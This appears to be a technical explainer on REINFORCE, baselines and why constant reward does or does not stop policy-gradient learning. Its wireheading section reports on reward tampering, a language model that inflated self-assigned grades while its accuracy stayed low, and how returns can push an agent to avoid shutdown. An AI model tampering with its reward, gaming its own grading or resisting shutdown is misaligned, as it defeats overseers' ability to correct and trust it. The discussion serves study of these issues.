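# Constant reward, baselines and vanishing policy-gradient updates

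## What is a policy-gradient update, and why would constant reward stop it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation (the state), picks an action and receives a number (the reward). A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. Policy-gradient methods are a type of reinforcement learning that directly adjusts how the agent chooses actions, in small steps. Developers have used them on robots, game-playing programs and large language models.

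An agent's policy is its way of choosing actions. Here, the policy is a probability distribution over actions, usually computed by a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. When there are finitely many actions, the network outputs a number for each one, called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Raising one logit makes its action more likely and every other action less likely, because the probabilities must add up to one. A language model is a policy whose actions are words and pieces of words.

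We can show most of what follows with an agent that chooses once, between actions A and B, before the episode ends. The policy is a softmax over two logits. It depends only on the difference between them, so we can fix B's logit at 0 and make A's logit the single parameter $\theta$. The probability of A is then $p = e^{\theta}/(e^{\theta}+1)$. At $\theta = 0$, the agent picks each action with probability 1/2.

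### The update rule

Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow an action. Often a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives an example of an episode with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.9. The returns from the four steps are 2.268, 2.52, 2.8 and 2, so the first action has a higher return than the last, even though its immediate reward is 0. The two-action example has only one step, so the return equals the reward.

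The basic policy-gradient algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent acts, the algorithm records the return $G$, and the parameters change by this rule:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the chosen action $a$ in state $s$. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number, and $b$ is a baseline, which can be 0 for now. The last factor is the score function, the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability. It points in the direction that makes that action more likely. In the two-action example, it equals $1-p$ after A and $-p$ after B.

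As Bista explains, REINFORCE differentiates only the policy's log-probabilities and treats the return as a plain number that weights the step. This is why it works even when the reward comes from a simulator or a human rater, which cannot be differentiated. Because the algorithm does not differentiate the reward, the fact that a constant has a derivative of zero does not imply that a constant reward gives a zero gradient.

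Suppose A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, with $\eta = 0.1$, $\theta = 0$ and no baseline. If the agent picks A, $\theta$ rises by $0.1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, and the probability of A goes from 0.5 to about 0.512. If it picks B, the reward of 0 leaves $\theta$ unchanged. The average change in $\theta$ per round is therefore 0.025 in favour of A.

Without a baseline, the update lowers the probability of the sampled action only when the return is negative. A return of 0.01 still raises it a little. Bista's description of the rule, that a high return makes the action more likely and a low or negative return makes it less likely, is therefore slightly inaccurate in this case.

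A baseline is a quantity that the algorithm subtracts from the return and that does not depend on the sampled action. It is meant to make individual updates less noisy without changing their average. The baseline is usually the expected return, so the difference measures how much better or worse than expected the outcome was. In the example, the expected return at $\theta = 0$ is 0.5. With $b = 0.5$, picking A raises $\theta$ by $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025$. Picking B also raises it by 0.025, since the weight and the score are now both negative. The average update is the same as it was without the baseline, but the individual update no longer depends on which action was sampled.

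REINFORCE has included a baseline from the start. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, expands the acronym as "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". The offset is the baseline and the eligibility is the score function.

The difference $G - b$ is called the advantage. The expected return varies from state to state, so implementers usually train a second network, the critic, to predict it. The difference between the return and the critic's prediction sets the direction and size of the policy's step, and it is also the error that the critic is trained to reduce. Instead of waiting for the full return, many methods use the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the reward plus the discounted value estimate of the next state, minus the value estimate of the current one. Bista describes it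 as a one-step estimate of the advantage, less noisy than the full return but biased if the critic is wrong.

Two later algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), matter for language models. PPO limits how far each batch of data can move the policy, and many implementations also rescale the advantages by their mean and standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many early efforts to train models on human feedback used PPO after word spread that ChatGPT had used a variant of it. GRPO needs no critic because it samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others.

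### Wireheading and the argument from constant reward

The idea that constant reward ends learning comes up most often in discussions of wireheading. The term goes back to 1954 experiments by Olds and Milner, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button for stimulation and forgot to eat and sleep.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artificial agent's intended reward, which would encourage the task its designers had in mind, from its observed reward, the number it receives. A reward process produces the observed reward. This process typically includes a program that computes the reward and a mechanism that gives the program information about the world. It sometimes also includes a channel through which users can correct the program.

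Reward tampering occurs when an agent inappropriately influences that process, either by altering the reward function itself or by altering the information that reaches it. Exploiting a loophole in an unaltered reward function does not count. Everitt and colleagues mention that tampering with the reward program or its output is sometimes called "wireheading". Others use the word more loosely, and the forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* opens with the observation that people apply it to several subtly different things. In the argument below, "wireheading" has a broad sense and means getting high reward by controlling the reward signal instead of doing the intended task.

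The argument is that a wireheaded agent gets maximal reward whatever it does, and its critic learns to predict that reward. No action then turns out better or worse than predicted, so the advantages are zero and learning stops. The arithmetic is right in the ideal case. With a reward of 1 at every step forever and a discount factor of 0.9, the correct value estimate is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and the TD error is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = 0$.

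Some people find such scenarios reassuring. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a question on a discussion forum, predicts that an advanced AI would "brick" itself by working out how to wirehead and then losing interest in everything else, including commands. AISafety.info's *what is wireheading* says that wireheading could be benign if it made the AI simply stop, but that a powerful AI might instead act to prevent anyone from interrupting it.

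### What has to be constant

The argument treats three separate questions as one: whether the average update is zero, whether each individual update is zero, and whether the agent stops acting. "Constant reward" has to mean something different in each.

The average update is zero when every action has the same expected return, even if individual returns are noisy. Suppose A and B both give a reward of 1 in the two-action example, with no baseline. Picking A raises $\theta$ by 0.05 and picking B lowers it by 0.05, so at even odds the updates cancel on average. They also cancel at other odds, because the rarer action gets the larger step. The same happens if both actions give a reward of 0.3. A maximum reward matters only because returns that have all reached the same maximum must be equal.

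Wireheading does not guarantee constant reward. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own, which replaces its reward function with one that is always at the maximum. That agent's reward would be constant, but in their main worked example the reward can still vary after tampering. In a small grid world, an agent earns reward for the diamonds and rocks in a goal area, and two tiles set whether each kind of object counts as $+1$ or $-1$. The designers want only diamonds. An agent that maximizes observed reward sets both tiles to $+1$ and then collects both rocks and diamonds, so its reward still depends on what it does next. The rats' reward also depended on their actions, because the stimulation came only when they pressed.

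Language models have shown the same pattern during training. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions and then grade their own answers. They trained the models with REINFORCE, using a moving average of past rewards as the baseline. When the model's own grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward on a summarization task climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under external grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

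A plot of that reward looks flat at the top, and because the baseline followed it closely, most advantages must have been small. The reward was flat because of the grades the model had learned to give itself. If it had given itself 0.5, it would have received 0.5, an advantage of roughly $-0.45$ against a baseline of 0.95, and the update would have pushed it back towards high grades. Reward also depends on the model's action in Africa and Ting's theory, where one action yields the maximal reward of 1 and every honest action yields less.

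Actions can lead to different returns even when the agent receives the maximum reward at every step. Suppose the agent receives 1 at every step, but one of its actions leads the operators to shut it down after that step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 1 after that action and 10 after an action that lets the rewards continue forever. The updates therefore push the agent strongly away from the action that ends in shutdown, even though it has never received any reward but 1. Constant return, in which every action leads to the same return, is thus a stricter condition than the same reward at every step. Everitt and colleagues make a related exception in a footnote, where they say that an agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function if that function already assigns maximal reward to all states. If the agent can be shut down, "all states" has to include being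 off for this exception to hold.

An individual update vanishes only when the return matches the baseline, so equal returns across actions are not enough. The return must also stay constant over time, without noise, long enough for the baseline to reach it. If both actions give a reward of 1 and there is no baseline, $\theta$ moves by 0.05 on the first round whichever action the agent picks, even though the average movement is zero. A baseline of 0.9 reduces the step to 0.005, and only a baseline of exactly 1 removes it.

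Changes to individual updates can affect the final policy even when they leave the average update unchanged. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared constant baselines in REINFORCE in settings including a four-room maze with goals worth 1, 0.6 and 0.3. With lower baselines, policies tended to lose randomness faster and get stuck on worse behaviour. The maze's goals gave different rewards, so the experiment doesn't test constant return, but it is a reason not to assume that learning ends when the average update is zero.

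Constant reward of any kind does not determine whether the agent stops acting. An update changes the policy's parameters, and the policy keeps producing actions with whatever parameters it has. If the two-action agent is frozen at $\theta = 0$, it will pick A half the time for as long as it runs. An agent would become idle when its updates stop only if its policy already favoured idleness. The same is true of agents that plan by comparing predicted rewards, since a tie among all plans gives no preference to doing nothing. AISafety.info's concern is an AI that acts to keep anyone from interrupting its wireheading. Such an AI would need no further learning if its policy already behaved that way when the reward became constant.

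## When is the average update exactly zero?

In the two-action example, equal rewards made the updates cancel on average. The same happens with any number of actions and any level of return, because probabilities always add up to one.

### The average score is zero

Fix a state $s$ and let the policy choose among finitely many actions. The average score weights each action's score by the probability of that action:

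$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the inner quantity divided by that quantity, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$. The probability in front of each score cancels the one in the denominator, which leaves

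$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

In the two-action example, the scores are $1-p$ and $-p$, and their average is $p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0$ for every $p$.

If every action leads to the same return $c$, the average gradient is $c$ times the average score. The average score is zero, so the average gradient is zero for any $c$. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) does this calculation for a language model that receives a reward of 1 for everything it writes. The average gradient is zero at every point in the text, as long as the model that writes the text is exactly the model in training.

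In an episode with several steps, REINFORCE sums one term per step. A term averages to zero when every action in that state has the same expected return, even if other states have higher or lower returns. Random rewards that don't depend on the action therefore average out too.

The proof relies on two conditions, which *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists for its own analysis. The set of possible outputs must not change with the parameters, and swapping the order of averaging and differentiation must be valid. A softmax over a finite list of actions satisfies both conditions, but a policy that picks a number uniformly between 0 and $\theta$ does not. Its density is $1/\theta$, so its score is $-1/\theta$ for every number it could pick, and the average score is also $-1/\theta$ rather than zero.

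The reward must also not depend directly on the parameters. Developers of language models often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and this penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities. Even when the reward is constant, the penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model.

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, express the gradient as the covariance between the reward and the score. This makes it clear that adding a constant to every reward changes nothing on average. If A pays $r_A$ and B pays $r_B$ in the two-action example, the average gradient is

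$$p\,(1-p)\,r_A - (1-p)\,p\,r_B = p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$$

Rewards of 101 and 100 therefore give the same average update as rewards of 1 and 0.

Constant return is sufficient for a zero average update, but not always necessary. If every action has its own logit in every state, the average change in a logit is proportional to the action's probability times the gap between its expected return and the policy's average, so all of these gaps must be zero. A policy with fewer parameters can have a zero gradient even when some actions are better than others. For example, a policy might have three actions with logits $\theta$, 0 and $-\theta$. At $\theta = 0$, each action has probability 1/3, and their scores are 1, 0 and $-1$. If only the middle action is rewarded, the average update is zero because no value of $\theta$ can raise that action's probability above 1/3.

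### When the sampler differs from the trainer

The average score is zero only if the actions come from the same policy that the algorithm differentiates. Large training systems often violate this condition slightly, because they generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same words. The generated text may also come from a copy of the model that is several updates old.

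Suppose the trainer gives action A probability $p$, but the sampler picks it with probability $q$. The average score is now $q(1-p) - (1-q)p = q - p$. With $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.52$, a learning rate of 0.1 and a constant reward of 1, $\theta$ rises by 0.002 per round on average. The policy moves towards the sampler even though the reward contains no information about which action is better.

Marek and Ryabinin split the average update into drift, the average reward times the average score, and signal, the covariance between reward and score. Under constant reward, the signal is zero and only the drift is left. If the sampler never changed, the trainer would eventually match it and stop changing. In practice, the system keeps copying the trainer's new parameters to the sampler, which reintroduces the same error, so the drift can accumulate.

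They tested the effect of such a mismatch by training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on an arithmetic puzzle while slightly perturbing the sampler's weights. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and most stable when they subtracted the average reward of each group of answers. The rewards weren't constant, so the experiment supports their account of drift only indirectly.

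The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each update by the trainer's probability for the action divided by the sampler's. In the example, weights of 0.5/0.52 for A and 0.5/0.48 for B bring the average back to zero. These weights can become very large for long texts, so implementers usually cap them. Han and Hu point out that with capped weights, adding a constant to the reward can change the average update. If we cap the weights at 1 in the example, the average weighted score is $0.25 - 0.24 = 0.01$, so half of the drift remains. Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the average score under the sampler, which removes the drift without importance weights. A baseline exactly equal to the constant return would also remove it.

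### When rewards are nearly constant

Most rewards are not perfectly constant. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the average gradient for a prompt must be small whenever the reward varies little across the answers that the model is likely to give. Let $V$ be the model's expected reward on the prompt and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward, with all rewards between $-1$ and 1. Their theorem states that

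$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \le 6\,L\,\kappa\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\kappa$ measures how much a small change in the parameters can move the logits.

The proof splits the possible answers by whether their reward is within a distance $d$ of the average. For answers within $d$, the part of the reward they share contributes nothing, because the average score is zero, and the rest contributes at most $2L\kappa d$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the other answers have total probability at most $\sigma^2/d^2$, so they contribute at most $4L\kappa\sigma^2/d^2$. Setting $d = \sigma^{2/3}$ turns the two limits into $2L\kappa\sigma^{2/3}$ and $4L\kappa\sigma^{2/3}$, which add up to the bound.

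A shorter argument gives a slightly stronger result. Since the average score is zero, subtracting $V$ from the reward doesn't change the gradient. The difference has an average size of at most $\sigma$, and no score is longer than $2L\kappa$, so the gradient's length is at most $2L\kappa\sigma$. For pass/fail rewards, *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) also derive bounds proportional to the standard deviation.

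These are upper bounds, so a large standard deviation does not guarantee a large gradient. *MMR1* (2025) proves that more variance gives faster progress, but it assumes that the squared gradient is at least some fixed multiple of the variance. The three-action policy violates this assumption at $\theta = 0$, where the reward variance is 2/9 and the gradient is zero.

Razin and colleagues extended their theorem to PPO. PPO collects data with a frozen copy of the policy, takes several steps on that data, and clips the objective when a probability has changed by more than a fraction $\delta$. The PPO gradient differs from the plain gradient by at most $12L\kappa/\delta$ times the total variation distance between the current policy and the frozen copy. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. It is zero at the start of each round, so the original bound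 applies there unchanged. The version of PPO in the proof uses the exact expected reward as its baseline and does not divide the advantages by their standard deviation.

### Small gradients at the top and at the bottom

The bound partly supports the idea that a policy stops changing when its reward is at the maximum. Rewards cannot vary much if their average is close to a ceiling they cannot exceed. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) makes this precise with the Bhatia–Davis inequality, which limits the variance to the distance from the average to the ceiling times the distance from the average to the floor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an average of 0.99, the variance is at most 0.0099 and the standard deviation at most about 0.1. At an average of 0.95, roughly where the self-grading model of Africa and Ting ended up, the standard deviation could still be as high as 0.22.

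The same inequality also applies when the average reward is near its minimum. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, and the policy picks A with probability 0.001. The average change in $\theta$ is $0.1 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 \approx 0.0001$, about 250 times smaller than when both actions are equally likely. It is just as small when the policy picks A with probability 0.999. So we can't tell from a near-zero gradient alone whether the policy is nearly perfect or nearly always wrong.

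If every update equals its average, the policy takes about 10,100 rounds to go from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5. Supervised training, which shows the model the right answer each round and raises its log-probability, changes $\theta$ by $0.1 \times (1-p)$ per round and takes about 79. Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this contrast for a simple linear model, in which training time grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$ for reinforcement learning and at most in proportion to the logarithm of $1/\sigma$ for supervised training.

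Their experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. On three of seven text-generation datasets, many prompts had a low average reward with almost no variation, and PPO did little to improve the answers to these prompts. On the question-answering dataset NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached a training reward of about 0.10, compared with 0.54 when supervised training came first. Higher learning rates and more random sampling did not help.

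Poor exploration could also have caused this, because a model cannot learn from good answers it never samples. To rule that out, Razin and colleagues built small classification tasks in which they could compute the exact average gradient over all possible labels. Reinforcement learning was still very slow on inputs whose rewards initially varied little, whereas supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward.

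In a follow-up, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a policy could quickly escape a region with small gradients. They proved that higher derivatives of the objective are also small there. The time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power $-1/3$, so dividing the variance by 1000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. A reward model can therefore rank every pair of answers correctly and still be a poor teacher if its scores are too close together. The theory assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but their experiments with ordinary sampled gradients, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, were consistent with it.

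*DGRO* (2025) proves a similar bound for data from an older policy, with the variance measured under that policy. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) analysed GRPO, which does divide by the standard deviation. For pass/fail rewards with success probability $p$, their bound is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the average gradient still vanishes as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, though more slowly than without the division. They then trained a small network to pick questions on which the reward was likely to vary. With this selection, five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters matched the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO on a large set of mathematics problems in 28 to 64 percent fewer steps.

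### The same reward at every step

The same reward at every step gives equal returns if the episode length is fixed, but returns can differ if the length varies, as in the earlier shutdown example.

Suppose the reward is always $c$ and every episode lasts exactly $T$ steps, numbered from 0 to $T-1$. At step $t$, $T-t$ rewards remain, so the return is $c(T-t)$ for every action. With $c = 1$ and $T = 10$, it falls from 10 at the first step to 1 at the last. The average update is still zero at every step, because the return depends only on the step and not on the action. Discounting changes the size of the returns, but they still don't depend on the action.

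This no longer holds if the agent's actions affect when the episode ends. Let $c = 1$ and the discount factor be 0.99, and suppose action A lets the episode continue forever while B ends it after ten steps. The returns are

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-0.99^{10}}{1-0.99} \approx 9.56$$

At even odds, the average change in $\theta$ is $0.1 \times 0.25 \times (100 - 9.56) \approx 2.26$. A single step of that size would raise the probability of A from 0.5 to about 0.91. If the reward is $-1$ at every step, the returns are $-100$ and $-9.56$, and the same size step lowers the probability of A to about 0.09. The average update is zero only when the constant reward is 0. A positive constant reward trains the agent to prolong the episode, and a negative one trains it to end the episode early.

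In CartPole, a standard beginner's problem in reinforcement learning, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent receives $+1$ at every step, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track. The reward is the same for good and bad pushes, so the agent learns only from differences in how long episodes last. The common version stops after 500 steps. Once the agent can recover from any single push and always lasts that long, its remaining return no longer depends on what it does, and the average update is zero.

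*Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) analyses a problem in which the agent receives the maximum reward at every step until it falls into a state that gives no reward. If it avoids that state with probability $P$ at each step, its expected return is the maximum reward divided by $1-\gamma P$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, raising $P$ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the return from about 9.2 to about 50. The gradient comes entirely from how the parameters affect $P$. An agent whose reward stays at the maximum only while it tampers has a similar reason to keep tampering.

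In all of these cases, the reward is constant only until the episode ends, and the algorithm implicitly assigns a reward of 0 to every later step. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) corrects for this by learning a reward for the state after the end and including it in the final return. If that state also gave a reward of 1 per step in the example above, the return from the final step would be $1 + 0.99/(1-0.99) = 100$. This equals the value of continuing, so every action would again have the same return.

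The correction was meant for imitation learning, where an agent learns a reward by comparing its behaviour with an expert's. Depending on the formula, this learned reward can be always positive or always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how the sign alone can push the agent to survive or to finish quickly. An algorithm with this bias can seem to work well on a task that happens to favour it. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tests, checks for the bias with two environments. The reward is always $+1$ in one and always $-1$ in the other, and in both the agent can end the episode early or continue until a time limit.

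Language models also control when their episodes end, because one of the tokens they can generate ends the answer. A constant reward for each completed answer gives a constant return, but with a constant reward for each token, longer answers get a larger return and the average update favours them.

### Time limits that look like endings

Many environments stop after a fixed number of steps only because researchers cannot run them forever. *Gymnasium* (2024), a widely used software interface for environments, distinguishes termination, after which no further reward is available, from truncation, which cuts off an episode that could have continued. When an episode is truncated, the algorithm should add the critic's estimate of the reward that would have followed.

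Confusing truncation with termination creates differences in value unrelated to the agent's actions. For example, suppose an agent receives 1 at every step forever, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a critic that correctly predicts 100. If the algorithm treats the time limit as truncation, the TD error at the cutoff is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 - 100 = 0$. If it treats the limit as a true ending, the value of the next state becomes 0 and the TD error is $1 + 0 - 100 = -99$, which heavily penalizes the last action even though it was no worse than any other.

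By itself, that penalty would average out, since it falls on whichever action came last. But the critic also trains on the false endings, and this can change the average update. For example, an agent might move along a long corridor with a critic that observes its position but not the time. The agent can only reach the far end late in an episode, when few steps remain before the cutoff, so the critic learns a low value for positions there. Suppose it assigns 60 to a position nearer the start and 20 to one further along. Moving towards the far end then gives a TD error that is $0.99 \times 40 = 39.6$ lower than moving back. The policy therefore learns to stay near the start, even though every step gives the same reward.

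*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposes the usual remedy, which is to keep using the critic's estimate of the last state when a time limit ends an episode. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that this change significantly improved results on simulated walking tasks, particularly on two in which the agent often reached the 1000-step limit. *rl-triton* (2026), a software library for these calculations, explains that the value stored right after a cutoff belongs to the first state of the next episode, so the algorithm needs a separate estimate for the state in which the old episode stopped.

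## What does REINFORCE do under constant reward if it has no baseline?

Without a baseline, REINFORCE keeps changing the policy under constant reward. The average update is zero, but the agent samples only one action at a time, and a positive reward makes that action more likely.

### A worked example

The two-action policy had a single parameter $\theta$. Most neural networks output a separate logit for each action, so one sample moves both logits in opposite directions. The policy depends only on the gap $g$ between A's logit and B's. If every action gives the return $r$, the gap changes as follows:

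$$g \leftarrow g + 2\eta r(1-p)\ \text{ after A}, \qquad g \leftarrow g - 2\eta r\,p\ \text{ after B}$$

Suppose the policy picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, the reward is always 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The gap between A's logit and B's starts at $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. Sampling A adds 0.2 to the gap and raises A's probability to 0.830. Sampling B subtracts 0.8 and lowers A's probability to 0.643. The expected change in the gap is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$.

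A's average probability does shift slightly, from 0.8 to $0.8 \times 0.830 + 0.2 \times 0.643 \approx 0.793$ after one round. The softmax curve flattens as a probability approaches 1, so a fall in the gap lowers A's probability more than an equal rise would raise it. For small steps, the shift is always towards 1/2, and its size is proportional to the square of the learning rate.

A constant reward of 0 leaves the policy exactly where it is. A constant reward of $-1$ moves the gap as much as a reward of 1, but in the opposite direction for each sample:

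| Constant reward | A's probability after sampling A | A's probability after sampling B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.830 | 0.643 | 0.793 |
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| −1 | 0.766 | 0.899 | 0.793 |

The variance of the change in the gap is $(2\eta r)^2 p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 here for a reward of either 1 or $-1$. None of the three rewards contains any information about which action is better.

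The steps grow in proportion to the return, so at a given learning rate, an agent that always gets the maximum reward moves more than one that always gets a mediocre reward. Long episodes make this worse by increasing the return. With a return of 100, as in the earlier example of an endless episode, producing the steps in the table would require a learning rate of 0.005 instead of 0.5.

### Larger batches

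Implementers usually average the update over a batch of samples before they change the parameters. Under constant reward, the result has a simple form. If a fraction $f$ of the samples in the batch were A, the gap changes by

$$2\eta r\,(f - p)$$

The update therefore comes only from sampling error. In the example, a batch of four As and one B leaves the policy unchanged. In a batch of 100, the number of As typically differs from 80 by about 4. With 84 As, the gap rises by 0.04 and A's probability goes from 0.800 to 0.806.

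The typical change in the gap shrinks with the square root of the batch size, from 0.4 for a single sample to 0.04 for a batch of 100. The shift in the average probability shrinks faster, in inverse proportion to the batch size, and is less than 0.0001 for a batch of 100. Only an infinitely large batch would remove the movement. If an implementer sums the updates instead of averaging them, or scales the learning rate with the batch size, the noise per update grows with the batch.

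### Does the policy lock in?

Two-action softmax REINFORCE with a fixed learning rate never becomes stuck on one action, even though every positive reward makes the sampled action more likely. This follows from a standard theorem about martingales, which are processes whose expected next value equals their present value. The gap between the two actions' logits is a martingale because its expected change is always zero.

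The gap's steps are also bounded by $2\eta r$. By the theorem, a martingale with bounded steps will, with probability 1, either converge to a finite value or swing without limit in both directions. The gap cannot converge to a finite value, because both actions would then keep a positive probability, and every sample would move the gap by at least some fixed amount. The gap must therefore swing without limit, so A's probability comes arbitrarily close to 1, later comes arbitrarily close to 0, and so on forever. The argument also works for negative constant rewards.

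A second derivation shows why a lucky run of one action must end. While the agent samples only A, the gap grows in each round by $2\eta r$ times B's probability. Adding up the rounds, we get

$$\text{sum of B's probabilities} = \frac{\text{growth of the gap}}{2\eta r}$$

If the agent sampled A forever, the gap would grow without limit, so the sum on the left would be infinite. The chance of never sampling B is at most $e$ raised to minus that sum, so it would be zero.

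The run can still be very long. Suppose A's probability has reached 0.99, with a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5 as before. The chance that the agent samples only A for the next 900 rounds is about 10 percent, and A's probability would then be about 0.999. Another tenfold drop in B's probability would take about 9,000 more rounds of only A. When A's probability is close to 1, sampling B multiplies B's odds by about $e \approx 2.7$, so the agent usually has to sample B several times before B becomes more likely than A.

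Because the steps are so small near certainty, the policy spends most of its time close to one extreme or the other. In a finite training run, it can look permanently stuck. Halving the learning rate makes the wandering about four times slower but does not stop it.

The starting preference gradually loses its influence. Starting from 0.8, A's probability reaches 0.99 before 0.01 in about 65 percent of runs, because the average gap stays at 1.386 while the two thresholds are at $\pm 4.595$. With thresholds of 0.999 and 0.001, the figure is 60 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as the thresholds become more extreme.

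The result depends on the fixed learning rate. If the learning rate shrinks fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite, for example as $0.5/t$ in round $t$, the total variance of the gap is finite and the gap converges. The policy then settles on a random mixture of A and B that depends mostly on the early samples. The policy stops changing because of the learning rate schedule, and would stop at any level of reward.

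Under constant reward, a neural network's parameters form a martingale, but its logits need not. The logits depend nonlinearly on the parameters, so they can drift on average, as A's probability did in the example. The two-action argument therefore does not prove that a large network will wander in the same way.

### Learning automata fix on one action

Learning automata, an older family of algorithms, store the probability of each action and adjust it directly. One of them, the linear reward-inaction rule, does converge to always choosing one action under constant reward. When the agent picks A and receives a reward, A's probability $p$ rises by $\gamma(1-p)$, where $\gamma$ is now a step size between 0 and 1. When it picks B and receives a reward, $p$ falls by $\gamma p$. Without a reward, $p$ does not change.

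Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the reward-inaction rule is a form of REINFORCE with a baseline of 0. Its adjustable parameter is $p$, the probability of choosing A, and its learning rate is proportional to $p(1-p)$. The rule changes $p$ by the step size times the reward times $1-p$ after A, or times $-p$ after B. The single-parameter softmax policy adds the same amount to its logit instead, and a given logit step changes the probability less when $p$ is near 0 or 1.

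Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, analysed the rule for a two-armed bandit. In this problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between the same two actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. They trace the rule to Norman in mathematical psychology and, independently, to Shapiro and Narendra in engineering. They illustrate it with a fund shared between two traders. Each day the investors check one trader, chosen with probability equal to that trader's share of the fund. If that trader's performance that day was outstanding, the investors move some of the other trader's money to the checked trader.

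Lamberton and colleagues mainly studied traders of unequal skill, but they also solved the case in which both actions have the same chance of a reward, including a chance of 1. The probability $p$ is then a martingale. Unlike the logit gap, it is bounded between 0 and 1, so it converges. With a constant step size and a reward in every round, the expected value of $p(1-p)$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\gamma^2$ per round. This expected value goes to zero, so $p$ converges to 0 or 1.

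The average of $p$ across runs never changes, so the chance of ending on A equals A's starting probability. If $p$ starts at 0.8, 80 percent of runs end on A and 20 percent on B. With a step size of 0.1, the expected value of $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.16 to about 0.001 in 500 rounds. In the fund example, if both traders were outstanding every day, one of them would end up with all the money by luck alone. If neither action were ever rewarded, $p$ would never change.

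Lamberton and colleagues proved that when the rewards differ, the chance of settling on the worse action goes to zero as the step size does. With equal rewards, a smaller step size only delays the outcome and leaves the odds at 80 to 20.

They also studied shrinking steps. With equal reward probabilities, $p$ can settle strictly between 0 and 1 if the sum of the squared steps is finite. One example is the Pólya urn, which contains black and red balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. Each draw makes the drawn colour more likely, just as a constant reward makes the chosen action more likely, but each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before. The share of black balls settles at a random value between 0 and 1.

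In 1992, Williams had no general theory of how REINFORCE algorithms converge. He conjectured from the reward-inaction rule and simulations that they usually reach a local maximum of expected reward, but sometimes get permanently stuck on worse behaviour. Later proofs contradict the second claim for softmax policies in simple bandit problems, where the probability of getting permanently stuck is zero.

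His simulations also included a policy that samples a real number from a normal distribution and learns the distribution's mean and standard deviation. He reported that with nonnegative rewards and no baseline, the standard deviation could shrink to zero before the mean reached any local maximum of the reward function.

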